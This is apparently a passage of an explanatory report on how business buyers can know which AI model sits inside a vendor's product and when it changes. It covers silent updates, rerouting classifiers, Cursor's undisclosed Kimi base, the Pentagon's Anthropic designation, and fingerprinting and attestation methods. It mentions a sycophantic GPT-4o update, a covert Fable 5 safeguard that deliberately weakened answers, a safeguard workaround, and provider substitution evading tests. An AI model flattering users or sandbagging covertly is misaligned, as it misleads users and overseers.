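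The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched it anyway. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The withdrawal began on 28 April and took about a day.

OpenAI's account covers only GPT-4o in ChatGPT and does not mention any other company's product. A company whose employees used ChatGPT probably received the update, since The Decoder (2025) reported that OpenAI rolled it back for free users first and for paying users later on 29 April. OpenAI did not say whether its business plans differed from other paid plans. Vendors that built products on GPT-4o were probably safer. Willison (2025), a software developer, describes ChatGPT's version as custom, so a vendor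 that requested a dated release through OpenAI's programming interface should not have received the update. A vendor would have received it if it used a model name that OpenAI pointed at ChatGPT's version.

### When a version retires

If a pinned version has an end date, pinning only postpones the change. On 31 July 2026 GitHub (2026) announced that on 1 September it would remove six models, including four Claude models, from GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant. It suggested a replacement for each, but not always a closely related model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it suggested Gemini 3.6 Flash, which belongs to a different line of Google's models. Individual subscribers on annual plans could keep Claude Sonnet 4.6, but business customers could not. Some administrators also had to enable the replacements themselves.

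*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared two neighbouring versions of a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by having each judge other models' answers and rank those models. The two rankings ordered roughly five of the 45 pairs of models differently. This does not show which version judged better, but if a vendor used Claude Sonnet to rank suppliers' bids, a buyer could find a different bidder ranked first after the upgrade.

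A model's answers can also change while its overall score stays the same. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026), researchers had Google's Gemini classify the same 12 mathematics tasks twice, seven weeks apart. Between the two tests, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini got seven right both times, but its answers on individual tasks had changed. A teacher who had learned which kinds of task to double-check might now be checking the wrong ones.

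### Claude Fable 5

Within a month of the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a filter had changed, some requests had gone to a different model, and users had suddenly lost access. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June 2026 with *classifiers*, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic estimated that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and promised to tell users each time.

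That average could mislead some buyers. Anthropic arranged for Opus 4.8 to handle most requests about biology and chemistry, so the buyer of a laboratory assistant built on Fable 5 could get answers from the older model most of the time. When the request comes through another company's product, the buyer learns of the switch only if the vendor displays the notice.

Anthropic initially kept one of the safeguards hidden. If a request concerned the development of advanced AI models, Fable 5 would reply with a deliberately weakened answer. Anthropic disclosed this in a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the day after the launch that the company had apologised after researchers objected and said it would make the safeguard visible. A buyer would have had little chance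 of finding the hidden safeguard by testing. If 0.03% of a buyer's requests triggered it, a random sample of 300 would have had only a 9% chance of including at least one, and the weakened answer would have looked like any other.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to a company statement quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. GitHub removed Fable 5 from Copilot the same day, three days after adding it (GitHub, 2026).

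Notion, which makes software for notes and project management, replaced the model instead. Its customers can build "Custom Agents" that carry out routine work, and some had chosen Fable 5 for theirs. Notion moved those agents to Opus 4.8, according to a copy of its notice in Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). The incident lasted almost 19 days and was labeled "minor". Notion kept the agents running and announced the switch, but an employee who used an agent without reading the status page might not have known that the model had changed.

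Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow, but its behaviour had changed. The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around the safeguards, and Anthropic had responded by training a stricter classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. A vendor that had written "claude-fable-5" into its code on 9 June would still have been using that name in July, but more of its requests would have gone to Opus 4.8.

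OpenAI also reroutes some requests. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), when OpenAI's monitors flagged a request to its programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as a possible cyberattack, the less capable GPT-5.2 handled it instead. OpenAI's own product displayed a notice of the switch, and the logs of its programming interface recorded it. Legitimate programming work often set off the monitors. In a February forum post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a paying customer described noticing that the tool was slower and felt different, then finding GPT-5.2 in the logs. A vendor can read such logs, but its buyers usually cannot.

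### Faults on the servers

A model can also give worse answers because of the machines it runs on. Anthropic traced weeks of complaints in August and September 2025 to three bugs, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises:

- **Misrouting.** Anthropic's system sent some requests to servers set up for a different length of text. In the worst hour, on 31 August, this affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
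- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting on some servers caused errors as the model generated text. Anthropic's bug could insert stray foreign characters into an answer, as Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, note.
- **A compiler bug.** A hidden fault in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Customers who reached Claude through a cloud host had less trouble with the first bug. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), listed only Anthropic's own services as affected. A buyer whose vendor used Bedrock could have read that notice and concluded that the bug had not affected Bedrock, when it had affected a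 small share of requests there.

Misrouting began on 5 August, and Anthropic described it publicly on 9 September, after fixing it. Pinning the model version would not have helped, because the affected customers were getting the version they had asked for. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load, and said users' detailed reports helped it find the bugs.

Server faults also affected buyers of other companies' products in 2026. In March AssemblyAI, which sells speech and language tools to developers, told customers that Claude models were producing errors more often. Its *Increase in error rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026) attributes the errors to problems at Amazon Bedrock. In early June, before the Fable 5 suspension, Notion temporarily disabled every Anthropic model after Opus 4.7 and 4.8 began to fail more often. AI Brief's *Notion restores Anthropic access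 after a Claude model disruption* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the failures to an infrastructure problem.

Notion sent the affected requests to other providers, according to Inshorts' *Notion disables Anthropic models after Claude outage hits users*. This kept the service running, as most customers would want, and would have improved the feature's uptime figure. But a customer that had tested Notion's assistant with Claude was now getting answers from a model it might never have tested.

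Some declines come from changes to the product rather than to the model or its servers. Users complained for six weeks in spring 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that three changes to the product caused the decline, while the underlying models stayed the same. Anthropic was both the vendor and the provider, so it could find the cause on its own, but outsiders often can't. The researchers who tested Gemini twice also tested Coteach, an AI product for teachers, and found that its accuracy fell over the same seven weeks. Coteach does not publish which model version it uses, so they could not tell whether an update caused the decline. With only 12 tasks, they also could not estimate its size precisely.

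### How often hosted models change

The best-known evidence of change comes from a 2023 study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, which found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. This was partly because the June version added markup around its code, so programs could not run the result directly. Chishti and colleagues cite the fall as a change without a new version. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the study compared two explicitly different versions. The study therefore shows what could happen to a vendor that used the general name, but not that a pinned version changed.

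Chauvin and colleagues looked for unannounced changes in the probabilities that models produce. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and gives every possible next token a probability. Some providers let customers see the highest of these. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 *endpoints* (each a model offered by a particular provider) every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities. These vary a little from hour to hour even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared each day's readings with the next day's and flagged a change only when the difference was large and far outside the endpoint's usual variation.

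They found 37 suspected changes in the equivalent of 42.8 years of monitoring, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in the five months from January to June is 1 − e^(−0.86 × 5/12), or about 30%. The rate differed greatly between providers:

| Provider | Endpoints | Years of monitoring, all endpoints together | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
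| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| All ten providers | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Although anyone can keep a copy of these models' weights, a host can still change the software and hardware around them or use a compressed copy, so they may be less stable than buyers expect. OpenAI's record of 6.9 years without a change is reassuring, but it is still consistent with a true rate of one change every 2.3 years. The two changes on Azure are too few to show that OpenAI's models are less stable there.

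A shift in probabilities also does not necessarily make answers worse. The method cannot distinguish a new model from a new graphics chip, and the providers did little to clarify the cause. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe a system that sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours and checks whether the pattern of answers has changed. In December 2025 it flagged a change at Parasail, a company that hosts open-weight models, and Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. A month earlier, the researchers had compared several hosts of the model Kimi K2. The system detected no changes at Moonshot, which made the model, but flagged DeepInfra's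 version at nearly every check. Two vendors could both truthfully say that they use Kimi K2 and still see very different levels of stability.

Some studies have measured how such changes affect answers. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models over 18 months as they predicted a property that affects how well materials conduct electricity. One model's average error shifted by nearly half a unit in a single day in November 2024, which the researchers trace to a change at OpenAI's endpoint. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same general name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

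### Whether a pinned version stays the same

Evidence of change in pinned versions is weaker. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that a dated GPT-4o release showed a strong effect in all eight runs of an experiment in May 2026 and none in eight identical runs in June. The researchers checked that the procedure and the model name were the same and concluded that OpenAI must have updated the model silently. OpenAI has not confirmed this. The effect was exactly zero in every June run, which could also point to a fault in the experiment.

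A smaller claim, that a model's behavior can change even when its weights are fixed, is easier to support. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one component of the bias in models' moral judgments halved over time while a related one stayed exactly the same. It concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", because a customer cannot also fix the software and settings the provider uses to run the model. The misrouting of Claude Sonnet 4 is a confirmed example.

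A model may answer the same question differently on a second run even if nothing has changed. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, 5.2% of verdicts changed on a repeat run for one version of Claude Sonnet and 3.6% for the other. A buyer who gets a different answer may therefore be seeing ordinary variation. When a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed one the next, Chishti and colleagues took this as a sign of a silent change. With three to five runs per prompt, the failure could as easily have been chance.

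Users' standards rise over time, so complaints are not reliable evidence that a model has been updated. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes on a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, all of them versions that did not change. In the 14 pairs of models that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat in 2024, so people had not become worse at telling good answers from bad. If employees start to complain about an assistant, the buyer should repeat an old test before blaming the vendor.

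### How much notice buyers get

The amount of warning in the documented cases depended mostly on why the model changed:

| Change | Warning |
|---|---|
| GitHub removes six models from GitHub Copilot | 32 days |
| Anthropic adds a stricter classifier to Fable 5 | One day |
| Anthropic suspends Fable 5 | None |
| OpenAI updates GPT-4o in ChatGPT | None |
| Server bugs degrade Claude | None; Anthropic explained them afterwards |

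Microsoft 365 Copilot customers got 15 days' notice before Microsoft switched on models that OpenAI runs itself. A large buyer can repeat a test in a month if it can try the new version while the old one is still running. GitHub Copilot's users could do that because they choose a model from a menu. Most business software has no such menu, so its buyers would need the vendor to offer a preview.

Notice periods also get shorter as they pass down the chain. Suppose Halden AI gives Tallyhouse 60 days' warning that it will retire the release of Corvus 3 that the expense assistant uses. If Tallyhouse spends 45 days adapting its instructions to the new release, Marta's employer has 15 days to test the result. If the employer's contract promised it 30 days, Tallyhouse would have to work faster or negotiate a longer notice period with Halden.

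Advance notice of filters, faults and suspensions may be impossible or unwise. Anthropic introduced its stricter classifier to close a known workaround for the safeguards, and a month's notice would have left that workaround open for another month. Chishti and colleagues propose that vendors set minimum standards for their own product and block any update that fails them. This works for new releases that the vendor can decline, but not for a filter on the provider's servers, which takes effect without the vendor's approval.

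A buyer can still ask for terms that allow for such changes. The vendor could promise to pass on the provider's notices within a day, record which model answered each request, and name in advance the model it would switch to in an emergency. Marta's employer could then test the assistant with the substitute model before it is needed. If the substitute flagged too many employees for claiming twice, the firm could have Tallyhouse turn the feature off during a suspension instead of switching models.

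## Whether a buyer can find out which model is inside

A promise to record which model answered each request is useful only if the record is accurate. A buyer can most easily find out which model a product contains by asking the vendor, who normally knows. But a vendor may leave the model out of its announcements, or may never have asked its own suppliers which models they use. Both problems came up in the spring of 2026, the first with a programming tool and the second when American defence contractors had to search their software for Claude.

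### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, had more than a million daily users and around 50,000 business customers in March 2026, according to Bloomberg figures in The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). On 19 March the company launched Composer 2 as its own programming model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) credited the model's improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining is further general training of an existing model, so a careful reader could have asked which model Cursor had started from, but the post did not name it.

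The answer was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* describes how a developer who goes by the name Fynn found this out within hours. Cursor's editor runs on the user's computer and sends requests over the internet. Fynn routed them through a debug proxy, a program that displays traffic as it passes, and read the name of the model in one of them:

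`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

Anysphere makes Cursor. "kimi-k2p5" stands for Kimi K2.5, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding its successes. A blog post, *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* (2026), suggests that the numbers are a date and a training step.

Fynn was lucky that the interception worked, because Cursor had blocked this method for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2. The Decoder instead credits the discovery to Moonshot's employees, who were certainly looking too. According to *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2*, Moonshot's head of pretraining commented publicly on similarities between the two models' tokenizers, the components that split text into tokens. He also questioned whether Cursor was complying with the licence, and two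 colleagues said Cursor had no permission. All three later deleted their posts.

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed the connection within hours. On 20 March Moonshot's official account posted its congratulations to Cursor and said that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation (reproduced in Willison 2026). Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to name it for the next model. Cursor's researchers then named Kimi K2.5 in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). A copy of the launch post saved in April linked to the report but still did not mention Kimi. Cursor named the base of the next version, Composer 2.5, on its product page.

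The problem predates Composer 2. Cursor never disclosed the base model of Composer 1, and when someone asked Cursor's head of research about it, he talked about reinforcement learning instead. An earlier KrASIA article, *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases*, had reported that Cursor and a competitor relied on Chinese models.

### Fireworks AI and the naming clause

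Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Fireworks also ran the model for Cursor during reinforcement learning, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. Customers' code would therefore go to Fireworks, and Cursor would have had no reason to list Moonshot as a subprocessor. The producer, lineage and licence fields in an AIBOM would have shown the connection to Moonshot.

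Kimi K2.5's licence also requires companies to prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5" in any product that uses the model, or anything derived from it, and has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The licence for the earlier Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI published on Hugging Face, has the same clause with that model's name. *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* puts Cursor's revenue at about $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, which is roughly eight times the threshold. According to the post, Composer 2's interface did not mention Kimi.

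This does not establish a breach, because Moonshot could have waived the clause in a separate agreement, though neither company has published one. But buyers could not have relied on the clause to learn about Kimi, because it protects Moonshot, which can waive it without asking Cursor's customers.

### Whether the base still mattered

Robinson defended Composer 2 as largely Cursor's own work. He said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), and that the rest was Cursor's training. The Decoder reports the same claim as a quarter of the "pretraining", which would be a different quantity. Robinson added that the extra training had made Composer 2 perform differently from Kimi K2.5. Cursor's own tests support him:

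| Test, as run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 |

The largest gain is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Moonshot's published score for Kimi K2.5 is 73.0, almost the same as Composer 2's. Even so, a buyer who had tested only Kimi K2.5 would probably have underestimated Composer 2 as a programming tool.

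The base still matters for reasons other than performance. A buyer may have a policy against Chinese models, or a researcher may discover that Kimi K2.5 follows a certain kind of hidden instruction. Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi K2.5 file, and Cursor says that 85% of the computing power went into its own additional training, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. If Cursor counted the same way both times, the computing power for its own training grew from three times the base's to almost six times. That share doesn't show whether the fault survived Cursor's training, so a buyer would have to test Composer 2.5 for it, and would know to do so only after learning about the base.

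Cursor compared possible base models on coding knowledge and other measures before it chose Kimi K2.5. People who defend trusting the vendor expect this sort of care. The comparison is also a reason to think that disclosure would have done Cursor little harm with buyers who cared mainly about quality.

Few buyers could repeat Fynn's discovery. Cursor's editor sent the model's name from the user's own machine, but most business software contacts the model from the vendor's servers. If Marta's employer inspected its network traffic, it would see receipts going to Tallyhouse but not what Tallyhouse sends to Halden. A vendor can also give the model any name it likes, and Fynn advised Cursor to "at least rename the model ID".

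### The search for Claude

Defence contractors had a legal reason to check which model their software contained. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a contract with Anthropic that barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon later asked Anthropic to drop these limits, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) reports that the formal letters were dated 3 March and that no American company had received such a designation before.

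The dispute concerned the terms on which the government could use Claude, and the department did not claim to have found a defect in the model. When the D.C. Circuit later reviewed the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority wrote that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. But Anthropic had built in those restrictions intentionally.

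The department used two laws. One covers military procurement for national security systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), reaches contractors through a standard clause that they must also pass on to their subcontractors. The government had issued only one earlier order under FASCSA, against the Swiss firm Acronis, according to Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Challenges DoW’s Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Contractors therefore had little experience to draw on. When an order may affect a contractor, the clause requires it to:

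1. make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it supplied the banned product to the government or used it in performing the contract;
2. report any such use within three business days;
3. report its plans for dealing with the problem within ten business days.

The clause defines a reasonable inquiry as one designed to uncover information the contractor already has, and does not require an audit by the contractor or anyone else. A company could therefore meet the duty by searching its invoices, contracts, account lists and correspondence with suppliers, without having to prove that Claude was absent.

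*U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026), from the law firm Taft, advised clients to check for Claude inside software subscriptions, developer tools and AI "copilots", as well as in their own direct use. Microsoft 365 Copilot was an obvious place to start, because Microsoft had turned Claude on by default for most commercial customers in January, though not in its US government clouds. A contractor could therefore have been using Claude for two months without choosing it.

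### What contractors could learn

Some uses were much easier to find than others:

| Possible use of Claude | Where a contractor could look | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Employees use Claude directly | Invoices, company accounts, network records | Personal accounts on personal devices |
| A vendor's product contains Claude | Subprocessor lists, settings pages, a written question | A model that the vendor reaches through another company |
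| A subcontractor's supplier uses Claude | A questionnaire passed down the chain | Anything the supplier does not know or reveal |
| Someone used Claude to write or check code | The developer's own records | Almost everything, if nobody kept records |

The last row caused particular trouble. Washington Technology's *Vendors struggle to navigate the Anthropic ban’s fallout* (2026) quotes an industry source whose members might use Claude to test a product's security or review its code, but not include it in the product itself. They did not know whether the ban covered this, and had found no official guidance. An AIBOM would not have helped, because a tool that checked the code is not a component of the finished software.

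Labrynth, which makes software for permits and compliance, had an easier search because it had built Claude into its products itself. It replaced Claude with Google's Gemini in the products it sells but kept using Claude internally for programming. One of its managers worried that the government might forbid that too.

By July contractors were receiving demands that went beyond the clause. Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) describes forms whose wording and deadlines varied between agencies and between offices of the same agency. One yes-or-no form was so badly worded that a contractor could arguably have ticked either box. Some large contractors wrote their own forms, which asked subcontractors either to certify a "verified absence" of Anthropic products after a comprehensive audit of internal systems and suppliers, or to submit a plan to remove them by a fixed date. Many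 questionnaires cited the federal law against false statements, so a careless answer could have serious consequences.

It is hard for a contractor to confirm that none of its software contains a particular model by asking suppliers. If it has 50 software suppliers and each answer has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Mayer Brown advised contractors not to certify more than they had verified, and to state which contracts and systems they had checked.

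The designation is still being challenged in court. In March, a federal judge in California blocked the order issued under the military procurement law. In August, the court found that the order was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But on 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026).

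As of early December, contractors whose Pentagon contracts contain the FASCSA clause must still look for Claude. Neither law stops a company from using Claude in work unrelated to government contracts, as Goodwin (2026) pointed out at the start of the dispute.

### Identifying a model by its answers

A contractor who doubts a supplier's reply could test the product, but asking it which model it runs on is unreliable. The vendor can instruct the model to give the product's name, and some models misidentify themselves. In December 2024, users found that DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT.

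*Fingerprinting* uses less direct questions. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, describe a method that works roughly like this:

1. The tester puts many questions to known models, each under a variety of instructions and settings.
2. The tester keeps the questions whose answers differ most from one model to another, whatever the instructions.
3. A program learns to recognise each model from its answers.
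4. The tester puts the same questions to the unknown product, and the program picks the closest match.

LLMmap identified 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy using only eight questions. It was designed for finished applications, and could still identify the model when an application used hidden instructions or document retrieval.

That accuracy is less useful in a search for one model. Suppose a contractor tests 200 products, ten of which contain Claude, and the test is right 95% of the time whether or not Claude is present. On average, it would correctly flag 9.5 of the ten and wrongly flag 5% of the other 190, which is also 9.5. Half of the flagged products would therefore not contain Claude. The contractor could use the result to decide which vendors to question again, but should not accuse anyone on that basis.

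The method also needs examples from the right model. A program that has examples from only 42 versions may mistake a newer version for an older, related one. If a question about weapons sets off a safety filter, a substitute model may answer, as when Claude Opus 4.8 answers for Claude Fable 5, and the tester will identify the substitute instead of the usual model.

A vendor's layer can hide the model better by restricting the output. Tallyhouse's assistant accepts receipts, not questions, and drafts a short note in a fixed style. If it returned only "duplicate" or "not duplicate", each answer would split the models into at most two groups. Separating 42 versions would take at least six perfectly chosen receipts, because five yes-or-no answers have only 32 combinations. In practice it would take far more, because most models would give the same answer for most receipts.

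Researchers have used fingerprinting to catch sellers who substitute models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 such services used across 187 academic papers and audited three closely. In about 46% of the fingerprint tests, the model did not match the one advertised. These services are far less reputable than Microsoft or Amazon, but a small vendor looking for cheap access could buy from one and unknowingly pass the wrong model on to its customers.

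### Comparing answers with a reference copy

A tester who has access to the genuine model can ask a narrower question: do these two sets of answers come from the same source? Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical test for this in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the advertised model, running on a trusted computer, and to the provider's service. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a single mismatch means nothing. The test looks at how similar the answers are on average, by counting the positions at which two answers have the same character. It then calculates:

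D = A + B − 2C

A is the average similarity between two answers from the genuine model, B is the average between two answers from the provider, and C is the average between one answer from each. The tester calculates D = A + B − 2C, which should be close to zero if the two sources behave identically. If A is 0.62, B is 0.60 and C is 0.55, D is 0.12. To judge whether this could be chance, the tester mixes all the answers together, splits them at random a thousand times and recalculates D for each split. If only eight splits give 0.12 or more, the provider is probably running something different.

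With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77% across various alterations, so it would typically miss about one altered model in four. In summer 2024, the researchers applied it to 31 commercial endpoints offering four of Meta's Llama models. Answers from 11 of the endpoints did not match those produced by the weights Meta had published.

A mismatch may come from compression, a changed setting or a software fault, so it doesn't prove fraud. But the buyer still gets something other than the published model. In 2025 Moonshot, which develops Kimi K2, released a tool to check whether other companies' versions of the model call software tools the same way its own does.

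Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that text-based tests have trouble detecting subtle changes and providers who try to avoid detection. If a provider used a cheaper model for a random fifth of requests, D, the measured difference in outputs, would shrink to 4% (0.2²) of its value for a complete substitution. A D of 0.12 would fall to about 0.005, and the tester would need a much larger sample to detect the substitution. A provider that recognised the test prompts could also send only those to the genuine model.

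Corvus 3 is a closed model, so nobody outside Halden has a trusted copy. Tallyhouse could compare a cloud host's version with Halden's own service, but it would have to assume that Halden's was genuine. Marta's employer could not make even that comparison, because it does not have Tallyhouse's instructions.

### Tracing a fine-tuned model to its parent

Neither method is designed for a model like Composer 2, which is supposed to differ from its base. A *provenance test* instead looks for similarities between a model and its suspected parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) bases its test on the observation that a fine-tuned model usually still behaves like its parent in many ways. The tester gives the same prompts to the suspected parent, the product's model and a group of unrelated models, then records the next token each one produces.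 If the product's model agrees with the suspected parent on 610 of 1,000 prompts, and with no unrelated model on more than 480, the closer match is unlikely to be due to chance.

The unrelated models are essential because all competent models complete "The capital of France is" in the same way. Agreement between two models is evidence that they are related only when it exceeds the agreement between unrelated models.

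On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90 to 95% of the parents the test named were correct (its *precision*), and it found 80 to 90% of the real descendants (its *recall*). Those models had at most four billion parameters (adjustable numbers), while Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion. Heavy further training could also weaken the resemblance, and Cursor says its own training used three times as much computing power as the base model's. The published accuracy may therefore not hold for Composer 2.

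Two models fine-tuned from the same parent may also resemble each other, so a match alone does not show which came first. And the tester has to think of the right parent to compare against. A buyer who compared Composer 2 only with American models would have found no match and might have concluded that Cursor had trained it from scratch.

The tokenizer gives a simpler clue, as Moonshot's head of pretraining noticed. Fine-tuning normally leaves it unchanged. If a product reports how many tokens it charges for, a tester can submit unusual words, computer code and Chinese text, then compare the counts with those from known tokenizers. A close match suggests a shared origin, though unrelated developers can adopt the same tokenizer. But many business products charge per user and never show token counts.

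### Proof from the hardware

All these tests infer the model from its answers. *Attestation* would have the server prove which software it is running. It relies on processors with a protected area that even the server's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter:

1. Before the model starts, the processor computes a hash of the software. The software must in turn check the hash of the model's weights.
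2. The customer's program sends a random number, so that the server cannot reuse an old reply.
3. The processor returns the hash and the random number, signed with a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer.
4. The customer's program checks the signature, compares the hash with one it trusts, and only then sends its data over a connection that ends inside the protected area.

Apple uses a system of this kind for some AI requests from iPhones. The phone sends data only to servers that can prove they run software Apple has listed in a public log. Cai and colleagues consider such hardware a practical answer to model substitution, because a provider could not substitute a cheaper model without changing the hash.

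A hash check has no error rate comparable to LLMmap's 5%, because a hash either matches or does not. But if the software does not check the weights, a provider can run approved software with the wrong model. Physical attacks are also possible. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which is hard for an ordinary hacker to get but which a dishonest host already has.

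The proof also has to reach the buyer. Halden could prove to Tallyhouse that it runs the 14 August release of Corvus 3, but Marta's employer would still have to trust Tallyhouse to send the receipts to that model. Tallyhouse's servers would need attestation too, with software that outsiders could inspect to see where requests go. The employer also couldn't tell which release the hash belonged to unless Halden published that information.

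For now, the vendor is much better placed than the buyer to run these checks, because it can query the model directly instead of through its own product. A buyer who cares which model is inside can ask the vendor to name it in the contract, check its provider regularly and share the results. If Cursor had been obliged to tell its customers in writing which model it used, they would not have needed a debug proxy to find out.

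## Whether disclosure has given buyers usable information

Supporters of component lists want vendors to disclose much more than a model's name, including its training data and known limitations, and they expect buyers to act on this information. Public model pages and European law give some idea of how much information buyers would get, and American rules for health records software provide evidence on whether anyone reads it.

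### AIBOMs for 97,940 open models

Researchers at the University of Alabama collected the records of 2,942,466 public Hugging Face models for *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, published in July 2026. They kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads and used the OWASP generator to make an AIBOM for each and score it out of 100. The generator multiplies the share of fields filled in for each category by the points available, adds up the results, and deducts a penalty if too many important fields are empty.

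| Category | Points available | Average points | Often filled in | Often missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required format fields | 20 | 20.0 | All of them | None |
| Metadata | 20 | 8.0 | Purpose, supplier | Compliance with standards, field of use |
| Basic identification | 20 | 16.4 | Name, version, licence (73%) | A description with real content (0.2%) |
| Model card | 30 | 5.9 | Type of tokenizer (62%) | Datasets (39%), technical limitations (17%), safety risks (10%), intended use (0%) |
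| External links | 10 | 6.8 | Download page, source code (59%) | Research paper (14%) |

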